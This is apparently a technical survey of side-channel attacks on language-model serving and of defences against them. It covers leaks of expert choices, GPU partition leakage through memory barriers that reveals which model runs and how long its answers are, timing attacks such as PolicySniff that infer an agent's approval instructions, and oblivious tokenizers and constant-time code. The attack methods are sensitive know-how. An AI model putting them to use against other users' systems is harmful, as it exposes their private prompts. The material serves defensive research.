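| Always fully powered | up to 12% | none |
| Always in the first power-saving stage | 8.1% | 2.5% |
| Always in the second power-saving stage | 5% | 11.1% |
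| Always in the deepest stage | none | 35% |
| Power down at context switches, fewer than 10 a second | under 2% | under 2% |
| Power down at context switches, nearly 1,000 a second | 11.6% | 30% |

Kalyanapu and colleagues consider powering down AMX at context switches the most practical choice and say it uses 2% to 12% more power. On a server that switches often, however, the 30% slowdown would matter more than the extra power. Keeping AMX fully powered would be better there, since it uses about the same extra power without the slowdown.

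Hiding the choice between ordinary experts takes much more computation. The model would have to run every expert and discard the outputs it doesn't need, so that the work doesn't depend on the token. Kalyanapu and colleagues calculate that this could make a model that uses 2 of 16 experts up to eight times slower. By the same reasoning, the expert layers of DeepSeek-V2 Lite, which use 6 of 64 experts, would need almost 11 times as much work.

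Defences with less overhead hide less. Ding and colleagues suggest running the chosen experts in a random order. This would make it harder to match each burst of activity to an expert, but would not stop Pageout+Reload, which identifies an expert by its place in memory. They also propose adding noise to the router's decisions or training experts to be less specialised, but expect either change to make the model less accurate or less efficient. Nuriyev and Kulp suggest periodically renumbering the experts so that an old decoder stops working. Neither study measured how these defences affect accuracy or efficiency.

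Operators can immediately start protecting the traces that their own software records. Nuriyev and Kulp advise operators not to log or export expert choices unless they protect those records as carefully as the text itself. Otherwise, an engineer might treat a list of expert numbers as harmless performance data and keep it long after deleting the conversation.

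## Leakage between partitions of one GPU

Two of Ding and colleagues' attacks on expert choices ran on an undivided GPU. A cloud operator can make such attacks harder by splitting the GPU into partitions, each with its own hardware. But *Behind Bars* (Gu, Levine and colleagues, 2026) showed that a customer in one partition can still identify the language model running in another and count the tokens in its answers.

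### Three ways to share a GPU

A program uses a GPU by launching kernels, which are functions that the CPU starts and the GPU executes. By default, a hardware scheduler on an NVIDIA GPU gives each program in turn the whole chip for a short time slice. Many programs can't use a GPU's full capacity, so NVIDIA also offers Multi-Process Service (MPS), which runs kernels from several programs on the GPU at the same time.

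NVIDIA introduced MIG in 2020 with its A100 GPU. MIG also runs programs side by side, but in separate partitions, each with its own slices of the L2 cache, the GPU's last-level cache. The H100, from the next generation, supports up to seven partitions.

| Mode | When programs run | What they share |
|---|---|---|
| Time-sharing (the default) | in turns | the whole chip, one program at a time |
| MPS | at the same time | compute units, caches and memory |
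| MIG | at the same time | the link to the processor and the board's power supply |

According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA claims that programs in different partitions do not interfere with each other in the L2 cache. NVIDIA designed the H100's version of MIG to support confidential computing, so that a confidential virtual machine could use one partition instead of a whole GPU. NVIDIA's white paper on confidential computing lists cache attacks as mitigated.

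### Reading the performance counters

The first attacks between GPU programs came before MIG. Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues (2018), in *Rendered Insecure*, considered Prime+Probe virtually impossible on a GPU, because thousands of threads use its small caches at once. (Later researchers managed it on GPUs without MIG.) Their spy program instead ran kernels alongside the victim's and read the GPU's performance counters after each of its own kernels. The counters covered only the spy's activity, but the victim's use of the same caches and arithmetic units changed the readings.

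The victim was a small neural network from a collection of benchmark programs. The researchers varied its input layer between 64 and 65,536 neurons and trained a classifier to recognise the size from 100 of the spy's kernels. They reported an F1 score of 86.6%. This score combines precision *P*, the share of guesses that are right, with recall *R*, the share of true cases found:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

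*Rendered Insecure* describes this as reconstructing the network's internal structure, but the experiment recovered only the width of one layer.

*Leaky DNN*, published in 2020, recovered much more of the architecture. *Time Will Tell* (2024), a study of timing leaks in language models, explains that the attackers turned MPS off to force the GPU to switch between the spy and the victim. The spy also launched extra kernels to slow the victim, so the slow counters could take more readings. The victim was training a network, so it repeated the same sequence of layers many times. The attackers used the readings to infer the types of layers, their order and settings such as their sizes. Wang and Oswald add that the spy and victim were in different virtual machines.

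NVIDIA had already responded to the 2018 attack. UC Riverside (2018), the researchers' university, announced that NVIDIA would let administrators block ordinary programs from reading the counters. NVIDIA's *Security Notice* (2018) rated the problem 2.2 out of 10, or low, and an update in February 2019 said that new drivers, the software through which programs control the GPU, were available. INCIBE's *CVE-2018-6260* (2018), an entry in a Spanish database of security flaws, rates it 5.5, or medium, and notes that the attacker needs local access to the machine.

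Blocking the counters also inconveniences developers, who use them to make their programs faster. Naghibijouybari and colleagues therefore suggested making the readings coarser and less frequent. They tested this on a related attack that identified websites from the amount of free GPU memory. Rounding that amount to multiples of 4 megabytes and limiting how often a program could request it reduced the attack's precision to about 4%. They expected the same approach to work for performance counters but did not test it.

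### Timing the other program's turn

Restricting the counters doesn't stop a program from measuring how long its own kernels take. *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) uses these timings to measure another program's time slices. Suppose a slice lasts at most 2 milliseconds and the observer launches a kernel that takes 3 milliseconds with the GPU to itself. If another program is running, the scheduler interrupts the kernel after 2 milliseconds, gives the other program a slice and then lets the kernel finish. If the observer measures 4.4 milliseconds in total, the other program's slice lasted about 1.4 milliseconds.

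The observer's kernel is an empty loop, so it needs no shared cache or memory. A classifier used a series of these measurements to identify which of 20 image models the victim was training, with an average F1 score of 94.40% across three generations of GPU. Other programs running in the background reduced the average to 73.74%. In the worst case, when the number of background programs varied a lot, it was 50.16%.

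*PolicySniff* adapted this method to infer whether an AI agent was instructed to ask for approval before consequential actions. The attacker knew the task and both possible instructions, and had timed the model with each. When the attacker and victim shared a partition of an A100, the attack identified the right instruction 94.17% of the time, compared with 50% for a guess. It was still right 88.82% of the time on tasks where the agent made the same decision under either instruction, so the timing contained information about the instruction beyond the decision itself.

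An operator would probably notice this attack. With a 1-millisecond pause between measurements, the victim's median response time rose from 2.5 to 7.5 seconds. A 5-millisecond pause kept the median to 3.8 seconds but reduced accuracy to 62.5%.

The researchers also ran the timing program in a neighbouring partition, where it detected no activity. MIG therefore blocks this kind of measurement, at least on an A100. But an empty loop barely uses memory, so this test could not have detected the leak in *Behind Bars*, which appears in the timing of memory reads.

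### Memory barriers cross the partitions

Separate cache slices rule out Prime+Probe, because the attacker's and victim's data never compete for the same cache set. Flush+Reload fails too, because the partitions share no memory. Gu and colleagues filled every set in one partition's cache while a program in another read and wrote memory. They repeated the test 1,000 times for each kind of access and found no evictions, except that a program shutting down cleared the L2 cache across the whole GPU. Shutdowns happen too rarely to reveal much to an attacker.

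They then looked for other kinds of interference and found it in memory barriers. GPUs can complete memory operations in a different order from the one in the program. For example, one thread might write a result and then set a flag to mark it as ready. If the flag becomes visible first, another thread might read an old result. A barrier between the two writes prevents this by making the first finish before the second starts.

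On the H100, a barrier in one partition affects the L2 cache in the others. Gu and colleagues used NVIDIA's profiling tool to monitor a kernel that only counted upwards and issued no barriers. The tool recorded fewer than 1,000 barriers when the neighbouring partition was idle, and up to 194,000 when a program in that partition issued barriers continuously.

Programs rarely issue such barriers themselves, but the same effect appeared whenever a neighbour launched a kernel, copied or freed GPU memory, or started or stopped a program. The hardware's design is not public, so Gu and colleagues inferred from measurements that the driver issues barriers during these operations.

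An attacker normally lacks the special rights that the profiling tool requires, so Gu and colleagues instead timed memory reads in their own partition. When a neighbour launched kernels continuously, ordinary reads took 0.6% longer on average, but individual measurements varied too much to be reliable. Reads with stricter ordering rules slowed by 0.7%, and their timing was much steadier. They normally took roughly 1,570 cycles, so the delay was only about 11 cycles. To detect it, the attacker ran about 12,000 threads at once and averaged their times.

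### From kernel launches to model and answer length

A language model launches a separate kernel for each matrix multiplication and for many smaller operations. The open model GPT-Neo 1.3B launched about 19,000 kernels to answer a single prompt. Launches are closer together during decode than during prefill because each decode kernel processes only one new token and finishes sooner. In this invented example, the model launches 600 kernels on each pass through its layers.

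| | Prefill, whole prompt | Decode, one token |
|---|---|---|
| Kernels launched | 600 | 600 |
| Duration | 300 ms | 60 ms |
| Launches per millisecond | 2 | 10 |
| Delay to the attacker's reads | smaller | larger |

The attacker sees a weak signal, then a stronger one when decode starts. In this example, 30 decode steps take 1.80 seconds and 31 take 1.86, so an attacker who can time the stronger signal to within a few hundredths of a second can count the tokens.

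Gu and colleagues tested two attacks on an H100. In the first, they tried to identify which of 20 language models the victim was running. They recorded 300 three-second traces for each model, using varied prompts. A classifier trained on these traces achieved a mean F1 score of 94.28%. The models were small, with at most about 3 billion weights. The classifier could choose only from the 20 models it was trained on, so it could not recognise a company's private model unless the attacker had a copy to measure.

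In the second attack, the attacker counted the tokens in answers from GPT-Neo 1.3B, and the count was exact 97.4% of the time for answers of 30 to 100 tokens. Prompt lengths were harder to measure because the GPU processes all the prompt's tokens together, in a stage called prefill, so one more token adds little time. The attacker could tell prompt lengths apart only in steps of about 15 tokens, with over 90% accuracy. With Llama 3.2 1B, prefill was so short that estimating the prompt's length was very difficult.

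These attacks did not recover text or weights. The lengths of the prompt and answer can suggest the type of task, since summarization usually involves a long prompt and a short answer, but they reveal little about the topic.

The signal can reveal more when the content of an input affects which kernels run. Gu and colleagues tested an object detector that does more work when it finds more objects. From its kernel launches, they distinguished light from heavy traffic in 50 road photographs with an F1 score of 83%. They also ran 20 prompts of equal length through a mixture-of-experts model and identified which prompt was running with an F1 score of 99%. The attacker had already measured all 20 prompts, so this doesn't show that the method could recover an unknown one.

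### Batches, neighbours and GPU generations

The length attack assumes the model answers one prompt at a time. If it answers several at once, the signal drops each time an answer finishes. The attacker may learn the lengths of all the answers but can't tell which prompt each belongs to. Gu and colleagues argue that customers who rent only part of a GPU often process one prompt at a time, while large services that use bigger batches need more hardware and are less likely to use MIG. Processing one prompt at a time is plausible for a personal assistant but less so for a small model with many users.

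Other customers' kernel launches also add noise, because the attacker can't tell which partition a barrier came from. Gu and colleagues measured this with a covert channel, in which one program deliberately signals to another through the delays. The channel carried up to 1.57 kilobits a second on an otherwise idle GPU, and 0.77 when two other programs were each launching 3,000 kernels a second. They did not report how noise affected the attacks on language models. A neighbour running its own language model could be noisier than the programs in this test, since GPT-Neo launches over 6,000 kernels a second if its 19,000 launches fit into one 3-second trace.

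The attack worked on the H100 and H200, but not on the older A100 and A30. Barriers cross the partitions on all four GPUs, but on the older two, launching a kernel doesn't trigger any. Copying or freeing memory does, so programs that do either often might still leak information. Drivers released between August 2024 and July 2025 gave the same results.

Gu and colleagues could not test MIG together with confidential computing because NVIDIA had not yet released a driver that supported confidential computing on individual partitions. It had released drivers for a single GPU in February 2024 and for several GPUs in February 2025. The results cast doubt on NVIDIA's claim that it has mitigated cache attacks, but they don't show whether the protected configuration leaks. Encryption alone would probably not stop the leak, because the attacker measures when kernels start and doesn't need to read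 the victim's data, but a driver for this mode might issue barriers differently.

Gu and colleagues reported the problem to NVIDIA in June 2025 and kept it confidential until October at the company's request. NVIDIA gave them no details of a fix for Hopper, the H100's generation. It said its newer Blackwell GPUs isolate partitions more strongly, which weakens the signal relative to the noise. AMD's MI300X has a similar partitioning feature, but the researchers had no AMD hardware to test. AMD investigated and said it would advise customers to keep following its existing guidance on side channels.

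### Other shared hardware

Partitions also share the PCIe bus, which carries data between the processor and the GPU. *Veiled Pathways* (2024) used contention on this bus to get around MIG's isolation without administrator rights. But a model that fits in GPU memory sends little data over the bus while answering prompts. Gu and colleagues therefore expect such attacks to work mainly against training, or against models so large that the computer keeps moving their weights in and out of the GPU.

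Partitions on Ampere GPUs such as the A100 share a TLB as well as the bus. An earlier attack used the TLB to identify image models in another partition, but only while they were loading. NVIDIA says it has fixed this on Hopper. Software that divides a GPU between virtual machines can also leave the TLB exposed. Jin, Guo and Zhang adapted Prime+Probe to the TLBs of virtualised NVIDIA GPUs and demonstrated two attacks between virtual machines.

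A program inside one partition can also read the whole board's power use. *PolicySniff* used this reading to send information about expert choices from one partition to another. Because the sending program deliberately varied its power use, the test shows that the partitions share a channel but doesn't show that an ordinary model leaks its expert choices through it.

### Extra barriers, fewer launches or a whole GPU

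A customer could rent a second partition and use it to issue barriers at random, which would hide some of the model's kernel launches in noise. Gu and colleagues suggest this but didn't test it. Their measurements give some reason to expect it to work, because barriers issued directly slowed ordinary reads in another partition by up to 3.2%, compared with 0.6% for kernel launches. The slowdown stopped growing once 512 threads were issuing barriers, so the model's launches might add little to the slowdown from a constant stream at that level. The customer would pay for the extra partition, and other users' programs on the GPU might run slightly slower. Issuing the barriers from the model's own partition would avoid the extra rent, but Gu and colleagues warn that it would slow the model considerably.

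Launching fewer kernels would weaken the signal. Programmers sometimes merge many short kernels into a few long ones to make a program faster, so this defence might also improve performance. But it takes a lot of engineering, especially when the software relies on closed libraries that use short kernels. Merging each decode step into one kernel would still leave one launch per token, although a single launch would be much harder to detect than several hundred.

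Renting a whole GPU prevents every attack in this section, because no other customer shares the GPU. In 2018, Naghibijouybari and colleagues dismissed exclusive use as probably impractical, and it is still expensive for small models, since a customer who needs a seventh of an H100 would have to pay for all of it. For a model that already fills one or more GPUs, exclusive use costs nothing extra. It also lets the customer use confidential computing without waiting for a driver that supports partitions. Prompts could still leak from the tokenizer on the CPU, as in *TDXRay*.

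## Constant-time code for language models

To close the tokenizer's leak in software, programmers must apply the constant-time rule to every step that handles the user's text. Dense multiplication can usually stay as it is.

Ohrimenko, Schuster and colleagues started this line of work with *Oblivious Multi-Party Machine Learning on Trusted Processors* (2016). They wrote data-oblivious versions of five machine-learning methods so that several organisations could pool private data in an enclave without revealing it to the host. One method was a neural network for images, and *Confidential Machine Learning Computation in Untrusted Environments* (2021), a later survey, reports that protecting its training added 0.02% overhead. Batina and colleagues note that the 2016 work left out attacks based on power and timing. Language models are harder to protect than image networks because they use table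 lookups and, in some models, expert routing.

### Choosing a value without a branch

A program can replace a secret branch with arithmetic that handles both outcomes:

```
Leaking choice

    if the secret condition holds:  result = a
    otherwise:                      result = b

Constant-time choice

    mask   = all ones if the condition holds, otherwise all zeros
    result = (a AND mask) OR (b AND NOT mask)
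```

If *a* is 0110 and *b* is 0011, a mask of 1111 gives 0110 and a mask of 0000 gives 0011. The processor runs the same instructions either way. The program has to calculate both *a* and *b* before it chooses, which takes almost no extra computation when they are single numbers but a lot when each is the output of a large sub-network.

Activation functions, which a network applies between its multiplications, suit this method well. Tyvodar, Rechberger and colleagues (2026), in *A Constant-Time Implementation Methodology for Activation Functions on Microcontrollers*, protected five of them: ReLU, sigmoid, tanh, GELU and Swish. The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1, and the usual software for it takes longer on some inputs than on others. The researchers replaced it with a ratio of two polynomials,

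tanh(*x*) ≈ *x*(1 + 5*x*²/39 + 2*x*⁴/715 + *x*⁶/135135) / (1 + 6*x*²/13 + 10*x*⁴/429 + 4*x*⁶/19305),

which takes the same additions, multiplications and single division for every *x*. At *x* = 1, the ratio matches tanh to at least six decimal places. For large *x*, however, it keeps growing instead of levelling off at 1. The program therefore uses a mask to select 1 or −1 once *x* is beyond ±4.97, where the ratio and the fixed value are equally inaccurate. The other smooth functions reuse the ratio. Sigmoid, for example, equals ½(1 + tanh(*x*/2)).

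The test chip was a Cortex-M4 microcontroller running at 84 megahertz.

| Function | Ordinary version: average cycles (range) | Protected version: cycles | Largest error measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 9 (no variation) | 108 | none |
| Sigmoid | 161 (121–212) | 108 | 0.00005 |
| tanh | 157 (122–225) | 108 | 0.00009 |
| GELU | 103 (96–503) | 108 | 0.0004 |
| Swish | 174 (134–235) | 108 | 0.0011 |

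Three of the protected functions were faster on average than the ordinary versions, which calculate exponentials more slowly. ReLU became 12 times slower, although its ordinary version already took a constant nine cycles. The researchers added dummy arithmetic to it so that an observer could not tell which of the five functions a network uses. A developer who publishes the architecture could keep the nine-cycle version. When only ReLU, sigmoid and tanh had to take the same time, each took 88 cycles.

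The test behind these errors used only whole numbers, so the table understates the largest error for Swish. Just above 8, the protected version starts returning *x* itself, which is too high by 8/(1 + e⁸) ≈ 0.0027. This error is still small, but Tyvodar and colleagues did not measure how such errors affect a complete network's accuracy.

To check the timing, they ran each function five times on each of 1,001 inputs between −500 and 500 and read the chip's cycle counter. Every protected call took 108 cycles. They also inspected the machine code for branches. They didn't study power or emissions in the same depth. Protecting weights from an attacker with a probe would still require masking.

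Random delays are a simpler defence but a weaker one, as the researchers showed. With delays added, ReLU took 10.0 microseconds on average, sigmoid 12.4 and tanh 14.5, while individual measurements typically varied by about 4.5 microseconds. One measurement therefore reveals little, but the average of 2,000 is accurate to about 0.1 microseconds. With about that many measurements, the attack clearly favoured the right function in all three cases.

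### Scanning a whole table

The safe lookup shown earlier scanned a table of only four rows. An embedding table may have 128,256 rows of 4,096 numbers. If each number takes up two bytes, one scan reads

128,256 × 4,096 × 2 ≈ 1.05 billion bytes,

or 1.05 gigabytes, instead of 8 kilobytes. Memory that supplies 100 gigabytes a second would take about 10 milliseconds to deliver it.

Whether 10 milliseconds per token is acceptable depends on where the rest of the model runs. A model with 8 billion two-byte weights reads about 16 gigabytes to produce each token. Reading that much on the CPU takes 160 milliseconds at the same memory speed, so the scan adds about 7%. If a GPU runs the rest of the model and produces a token every 10 milliseconds, a scan on the CPU could double the time per token. The GPU could do the scan much faster, because its memory is often more than ten times as fast.

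Scanning is more practical for the table that converts output tokens back into text. Llama 3.1's longest token has 256 characters. If every entry took up 256 bytes, a scan would read 33 megabytes in about a third of a millisecond.

The tokenizer is harder because it makes many lookups to split each word. *OTRO*, Lee and colleagues' paper on a data-oblivious tokenizer, measured about 15.5 lookups per token for Llama 3.1. The tables hold about 408,000 entries, or 6.5 megabytes at 16 bytes each. Scanning the full tables for every lookup would take about 1 millisecond per token at 100 gigabytes a second, compared with 0.04 milliseconds per token for prefill on an H100 GPU. Tokenizing a 10,000-token prompt would take about 10 seconds.

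### Oblivious RAM and oblivious hash maps

Oblivious RAM (ORAM) hides which entry a program reads without reading the whole table each time. It moves entries around in a secret random order, so any two series of lookups of the same length look alike to an observer.

In the square-root version, a table of four rows also gets two dummy rows, and the program shuffles all six in memory. Suppose row 2 is in place 5 and the first dummy is in place 1. When the program needs row 2, it reads place 5 and keeps a copy in a small store called the stash. If it needs row 2 again, it finds the copy in the stash but still reads the dummy in place 1. The observer sees reads from places 5 and 1, as if the program had needed two different rows. To hide whether the stash holds the row, the program scans the whole stash on every lookup. After two lookups, it must shuffle everything again. In general, a table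 of *N* rows has √*N* dummies and needs a new shuffle after every √*N* lookups.

Tree-based ORAM spreads this work out. It stores the rows in a binary tree and assigns each row to a random path from the root to a leaf. A lookup reads the row's whole path, then assigns the row to a new one. The program also needs a list of which path each row is on, and reading that list at a secret position would leak which row was looked up. So it stores the list in further, smaller trees, which adds work to every lookup.

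Lee and colleagues compared the two designs on Llama 3.1's tokenizer:

| Design | Tokenizer time compared with no protection |
|---|---|
| Tree-based ORAM | 19.3 times |
| Square-root ORAM, without the shuffles | 3.6 times |
| Square-root ORAM, with the shuffles | 114.1 times |

ORAM works on numbered rows, but a tokenizer starts with text and needs a hash table to find the right row. An oblivious hash map hides this lookup too. Cuckoo hashing gives every key two possible places, and the program must read both through the ORAM so that an observer can't tell which one held the key. OTRO uses the processor's registers to calculate a single place for each key without reading memory, and then reads all 16 entries stored there. With the same tree-based ORAM, OTRO produced the first token 1.63 to 1.83 times as fast as cuckoo hashing.

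Other researchers have applied ORAM to embedding tables. *LAORAM* (Rajat, Wang and Annavaram, 2021) presents a version for training, tested with tables from a recommendation system and a language model. *Efficient Memory Side-Channel Protection for Embedding Generation in Machine Learning* (Umar, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) also addresses both kinds of model. Another option is deep hash embedding, which calculates each token's row with a small network instead of reading it from a table.

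### A data-oblivious tokenizer for Llama 3.2

Hornetz and colleagues built an oblivious map as a defence against their own attack on encrypted virtual machines. It maps each of Llama 3.2's 128,256 tokens to its number. Every key must have the same length, because otherwise the amount of memory read would reveal the token's length. The longest token is 128 bytes. Keys of that length waste space on shorter tokens, but shorter keys would leave some tokens out.

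| Key size | Share of tokens in Wikipedia text that don't fit |
|---|---|
| 64 bytes | 0.0002% |
| 32 bytes | 0.0018% |
| 16 bytes | 0.045% |
| 8 bytes | 10.06% |

With 32-byte keys, the map leaves out 3,976 tokens, but these make up only about two in every 100,000 tokens of real text. The tokenizer would have to build them from smaller pieces, so the model would occasionally receive a slightly different sequence of tokens.

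Lookups took 52.52 to 369.15 times as long as in an ordinary hash table, but still only microseconds per token. Hornetz and colleagues consider this overhead acceptable because running the model takes far longer. They measured it by looking up 100,000 tokens on a desktop processor, not by running a complete model in a confidential virtual machine. The map hides which entry each lookup uses, but an observer can still count the lookups.

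Lee and colleagues call this kind of defence impractical. In their tests, even a faster tokenizer based on tree ORAM made the wait for the first token 3.1 times as long on average. But their prompts had between 2,000 and 100,000 words. Hornetz and colleagues made their claim about short prompts and expected long ones to need a more efficient method. For a question of one or two sentences, a few extra microseconds per token would be hard to notice.

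### Shuffling in the background

OTRO is designed for long prompts. It uses square-root ORAM, which has fast lookups but slow shuffles, and avoids making the tokenizer wait for the shuffles. The tokenizer's tables never change while the model is running, so the program can keep many copies of them, each in a different secret order. When one copy needs a new shuffle, the tokenizer switches to the next.

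Lee and colleagues also enlarged the stash from about 640 entries to 16,000 for Llama 3.1, which makes shuffles rarer. At 17.7 lookups per word, a prompt of 100,000 words would still use up

100,000 × 17.7 / 16,000 ≈ 111 copies.

OTRO splits the prompt into chunks to avoid storing so many copies. While the GPU processes one chunk, the CPU tokenizes the next and shuffles the used copies. Llama 3.1 then needs only 29 copies, which use about 1.6 gigabytes of memory.

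The researchers tested the system in an Intel TDX virtual machine connected to an H100. With prompts of 2,000 words, it took 1.8 to 2.1 times as long as an unprotected system to produce the first token, although the wait was only about 260 milliseconds. With 100,000 words, it was 2.4% faster than the unprotected system for Llama 3.1 8B because it tokenized the prompt in chunks, while the unprotected system tokenized the whole prompt before starting the GPU. The unprotected system could save time by working in chunks too. When many users sent prompts at once, the number of requests the protected system handled per second was within 2% of the unprotected system's.

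The method worked less well for Gemma 3 4B, a small model with a large vocabulary. The GPU processed each chunk too quickly for the CPU to finish its shuffles, so the first token still took 1.4 to 1.9 times as long with prompts above 16,000 words. Detokenization was much easier to protect because it requires only one lookup per output token. Using tree-based ORAM for this step took 50 to 68 megabytes and changed the time between tokens by less than 1%.

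OTRO also turns off two tokenizer shortcuts that do less work for some words than for others. One stores recent merges, and the other skips the merging process if a whole word is already a token. One secret-dependent branch remains in the code that compares keys. It doesn't change which cache lines the program reads, so it is outside the threat model, but someone observing the branch predictor might learn from it. Lee and colleagues say a conditional-move instruction would remove the branch.

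### What length still reveals

Even if every lookup looks the same, the number of lookups depends on the prompt. In tests with Llama 3.1, it was close to

3.20 × (length in bytes) + 11.26,

with small differences that depended on the words. To find out how much this reveals, Lee and colleagues imagined an attacker who knows that a prompt is one of 20,000 from a public collection. Identifying it takes log₂ 20,000 ≈ 14.3 bits of information.

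| What the attacker sees | Bits left to find | Prompts that still fit |
|---|---|---|
| Length in bytes | 5.54 | about 47 |
| Length and exact number of lookups | 1.60 | about 3 |
| Length and padded number of lookups | 5.53 | about 46 |

OTRO's padding adds dummy lookups until the total is a multiple of 1,600. This takes at most about 92 milliseconds, some of which overlaps with the GPU's work, and removes nearly all the information that the count added. The padding doesn't hide the prompt's length, which alone narrowed prompts longer than 500 bytes to about two candidates on average. The attacker in this test already had a copy of every possible prompt, so the result applies best to standard forms or known documents. Length would reveal much less about a message that someone has just written.

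A service can hide more by padding each prompt to one of a few fixed lengths. If the lengths are 512 and 1,024 tokens, a 520-token prompt is padded to 1,024 and takes almost twice as much work. Padding every prompt to Llama 3.1's limit of 128,000 tokens would hide its length completely, but at the measured speed of 25,000 tokens a second, even a one-word prompt would take about five seconds to process. The service would have to pad answers separately, because their length is also visible while the model produces them.

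A server could similarly hide how many people are using it by processing prompts in fixed batches of 32 and filling any empty slots with dummies. With eight real prompts in a batch, three-quarters of the work would be wasted.

### The price of running every path

Running every expert in a model that normally uses 6 of 64 would mean almost 11 times as much work in the expert layers.

Giving each expert a fixed number of slots would take less computation. Suppose a batch has 32 tokens and each token goes to six experts, which makes 192 assignments, or an average of three for each of the 64 experts. If every expert always processes eight slots, with dummies filling the empty ones, the model processes 512 slots, about 2.7 times the normal work. An observer who counts tokens per expert sees eight every time. If more than eight tokens go to the same expert, the model can either drop the extra tokens,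 which may make its answers worse, or process them separately, which reveals that the expert received more than eight. The step that places tokens in slots would also have to be data-oblivious.

Early exits leave less room for compromise. If 60% of inputs leave a 24-layer network after layer 12, the average input passes through

0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 24 = 16.8 layers.

Running all 24 layers every time would hide the exits but take 43% more work, which removes the benefit of having them. Waiting instead of doing the remaining arithmetic would still leak the exits, because the idle matrix unit in *GATEBLEED* revealed them even when the total time stayed the same.

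### When correct source code still leaks

A compiler can turn correct source code into a program that leaks, as the BearSSL example showed. Tyvodar and colleagues wrote ReLU as an ordinary conditional expression, which their compiler turned into a constant-time instruction. The same kind of expression produced uneven timing in the other functions, so they used explicit masks there. The masks still worked at three levels of compiler optimisation, but the researchers warn that optimising a whole program at once could break them. A debug build was also unsuitable. Developers who check the machine code, as Intel advises, therefore need to repeat the check whenever they change the compiler or its settings.

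The processor can also make the running time of constant-time code depend on its data. Dizani and colleagues found that Intel's matrix unit ran faster when its inputs contained more zeros, even though the program issued the same instructions.

*Hertzbleed*, published by Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues in 2022, exploited the link between a processor's power use and its clock speed. Suppose a calculation always takes 3 million cycles. At 3.00 gigahertz it takes 1.00 millisecond, but if one input makes the processor draw more power and the clock drops to 2.97 gigahertz, it takes 1.01 milliseconds. The researchers used such differences to recover keys over a network from constant-time implementations of SIKE, an encryption scheme. Fixing the clock at a speed the processor can always sustain removes this signal, but prevents the processor from running faster on lighter work.

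*GoFetch*, published by Chen, Wang and colleagues in 2024, exploited a prefetcher in Apple processors. Like the Intel feature that caused false hits in the embedding-table attack, it treats any value in memory that looks like an address as one and fetches the data stored there. The attacker chooses an input that makes an intermediate value look like an address only if a guess about the secret key is right, then checks the cache to see whether the prefetcher fetched from that address. The victim's program never uses the secret as an address, so its source code follows the constant-time rule. The attack recovered keys from several cryptographic programs.

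*SplittingSecrets* (2026) notes that Apple's A-series and M-series processors and Intel's processors from the 13th generation onwards have prefetchers of this kind. Its defence has the compiler store each secret with a prefix that keeps the value from working as an address. The prefixes take up space, which could be a serious drawback for a language model that holds gigabytes of private data. *Hertzbleed* and *GoFetch* both targeted cryptographic keys, and neither showed that its method could recover a prompt.

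Some processors have a mode in which the instructions on a published list take the same time whatever numbers they process. Intel calls it Data Operand Independent Timing Mode, and Arm calls it Data Independent Timing. The mode also turns off the prefetcher on some chips, including Apple's M3 but not the M1 or M2. It doesn't remove the frequency changes that *Hertzbleed* used, or guarantee the timing of instructions that aren't on the list.

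Developers can check their programs with tools made for cryptography. One, ctgrind, marks secret data as uninitialised memory and uses Valgrind, a debugging program, to report any branch or address that depends on it. Another, dudect, times a program on two groups of inputs and uses a statistical test to check whether the times differ. Both examine only the inputs that the developer tries. A third, ct-verif, analyses the code and can prove that it follows the rule, but the proof doesn't cover how a particular processor behaves.

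A developer could also use TDXRay to test a tokenizer for leaks by tracing two prompts of the same length and comparing the records. With an ordinary tokenizer, the records will differ wherever the words do. The memory locations an oblivious tokenizer reads change randomly between runs, so the developer would need to trace each prompt many times and check that the two sets of records are statistically alike.

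## What private AI services promise about side channels

Intel leaves it to software developers to stop side-channel leaks from TDX virtual machines. In its response to *TDXRay*, Intel called the leak "architecturally permitted observation of shared microarchitectural resources", meaning that the host saw only what the design allows it to see. Hornetz and colleagues say that Intel's threat model explicitly excludes such side channels, though Intel's response does not say so as directly.

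Intel's security documentation for Linux guests lists the Intel hardware, the TDX module and all the software inside the guest as trusted. "Trusted" means that the protection depends on these parts, so a leaky tokenizer counts as trusted too. A review of TDX 1.5 published by Google left out attacks that reveal a guest's memory accesses, although the reviewers knew of the risk. Its findings therefore don't cover attacks like *TDXRay*.

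AMD sets a similar limit for SEV-SNP, its technology for confidential virtual machines. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper on a service that summarises and drafts messages, notes that AMD considers side channels such as Prime+Probe out of scope. The risk also exists on AMD hardware, where a research tool called *SNPeek* lets the host trace a guest's use of memory pages and the cache.

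### What attestation proves

Private AI services rely on attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about the software it is running so that someone elsewhere can check it. In Meta's service, it works roughly like this:

1. When the virtual machine starts, AMD's security processor calculates a hash, or fingerprint, of its startup software.
2. The user's phone sends a random number. The virtual machine creates a new pair of encryption keys, and the security processor signs a report that covers the fingerprint, the random number and the public key. It signs with a secret key unique to the chip.
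3. The phone checks the signature against AMD's certificates and confirms that the random number matches, which rules out an old report. It also checks for proof that the fingerprint appears in a public log run by Cloudflare, an outside company.
4. The phone then sends the messages, encrypted so that only that virtual machine can read them.

Attestation proves which program is running, but not that the program is free of leaks. A tokenizer with an ordinary hash table leaks just as much after the phone has verified it. The public log helps indirectly, because Meta has committed to releasing the logged programs to eligible researchers, who can look for leaks.

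### How three services deal with a malicious host

| | Apple Private Cloud Compute on Google Cloud | Google Private AI Compute | Meta Private Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor protection | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP | AMD SEV-SNP |
| AI chips | NVIDIA GPUs | Google's own TPUs | NVIDIA H100 GPUs |
| Host software | must pass Apple's checks | must pass Google's internal checks | treated as hostile |
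| Sharing between users | share inference software | not specified | share virtual machines |
| Statement on side channels | doesn't rely on protected hardware alone | none | notes AMD's exclusion and suggests other controls |

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 on its own chips and has since extended it to Google's data centres. Of the three documents, only Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* names side-channel attacks by someone with privileged access and offers a specific defence. Apple treats all the software, from the firmware and the host's operating system to the application, as something it must verify and publish. *TDXRay* needed a modified host kernel, so an Apple device should refuse to send a prompt to a machine running one.

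This defence works only if nobody can take over the approved host software after the check. Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections during a summer preview. The announcement doesn't specify whether the tokenizer is data-oblivious or whether other Google Cloud customers can use the same machines.

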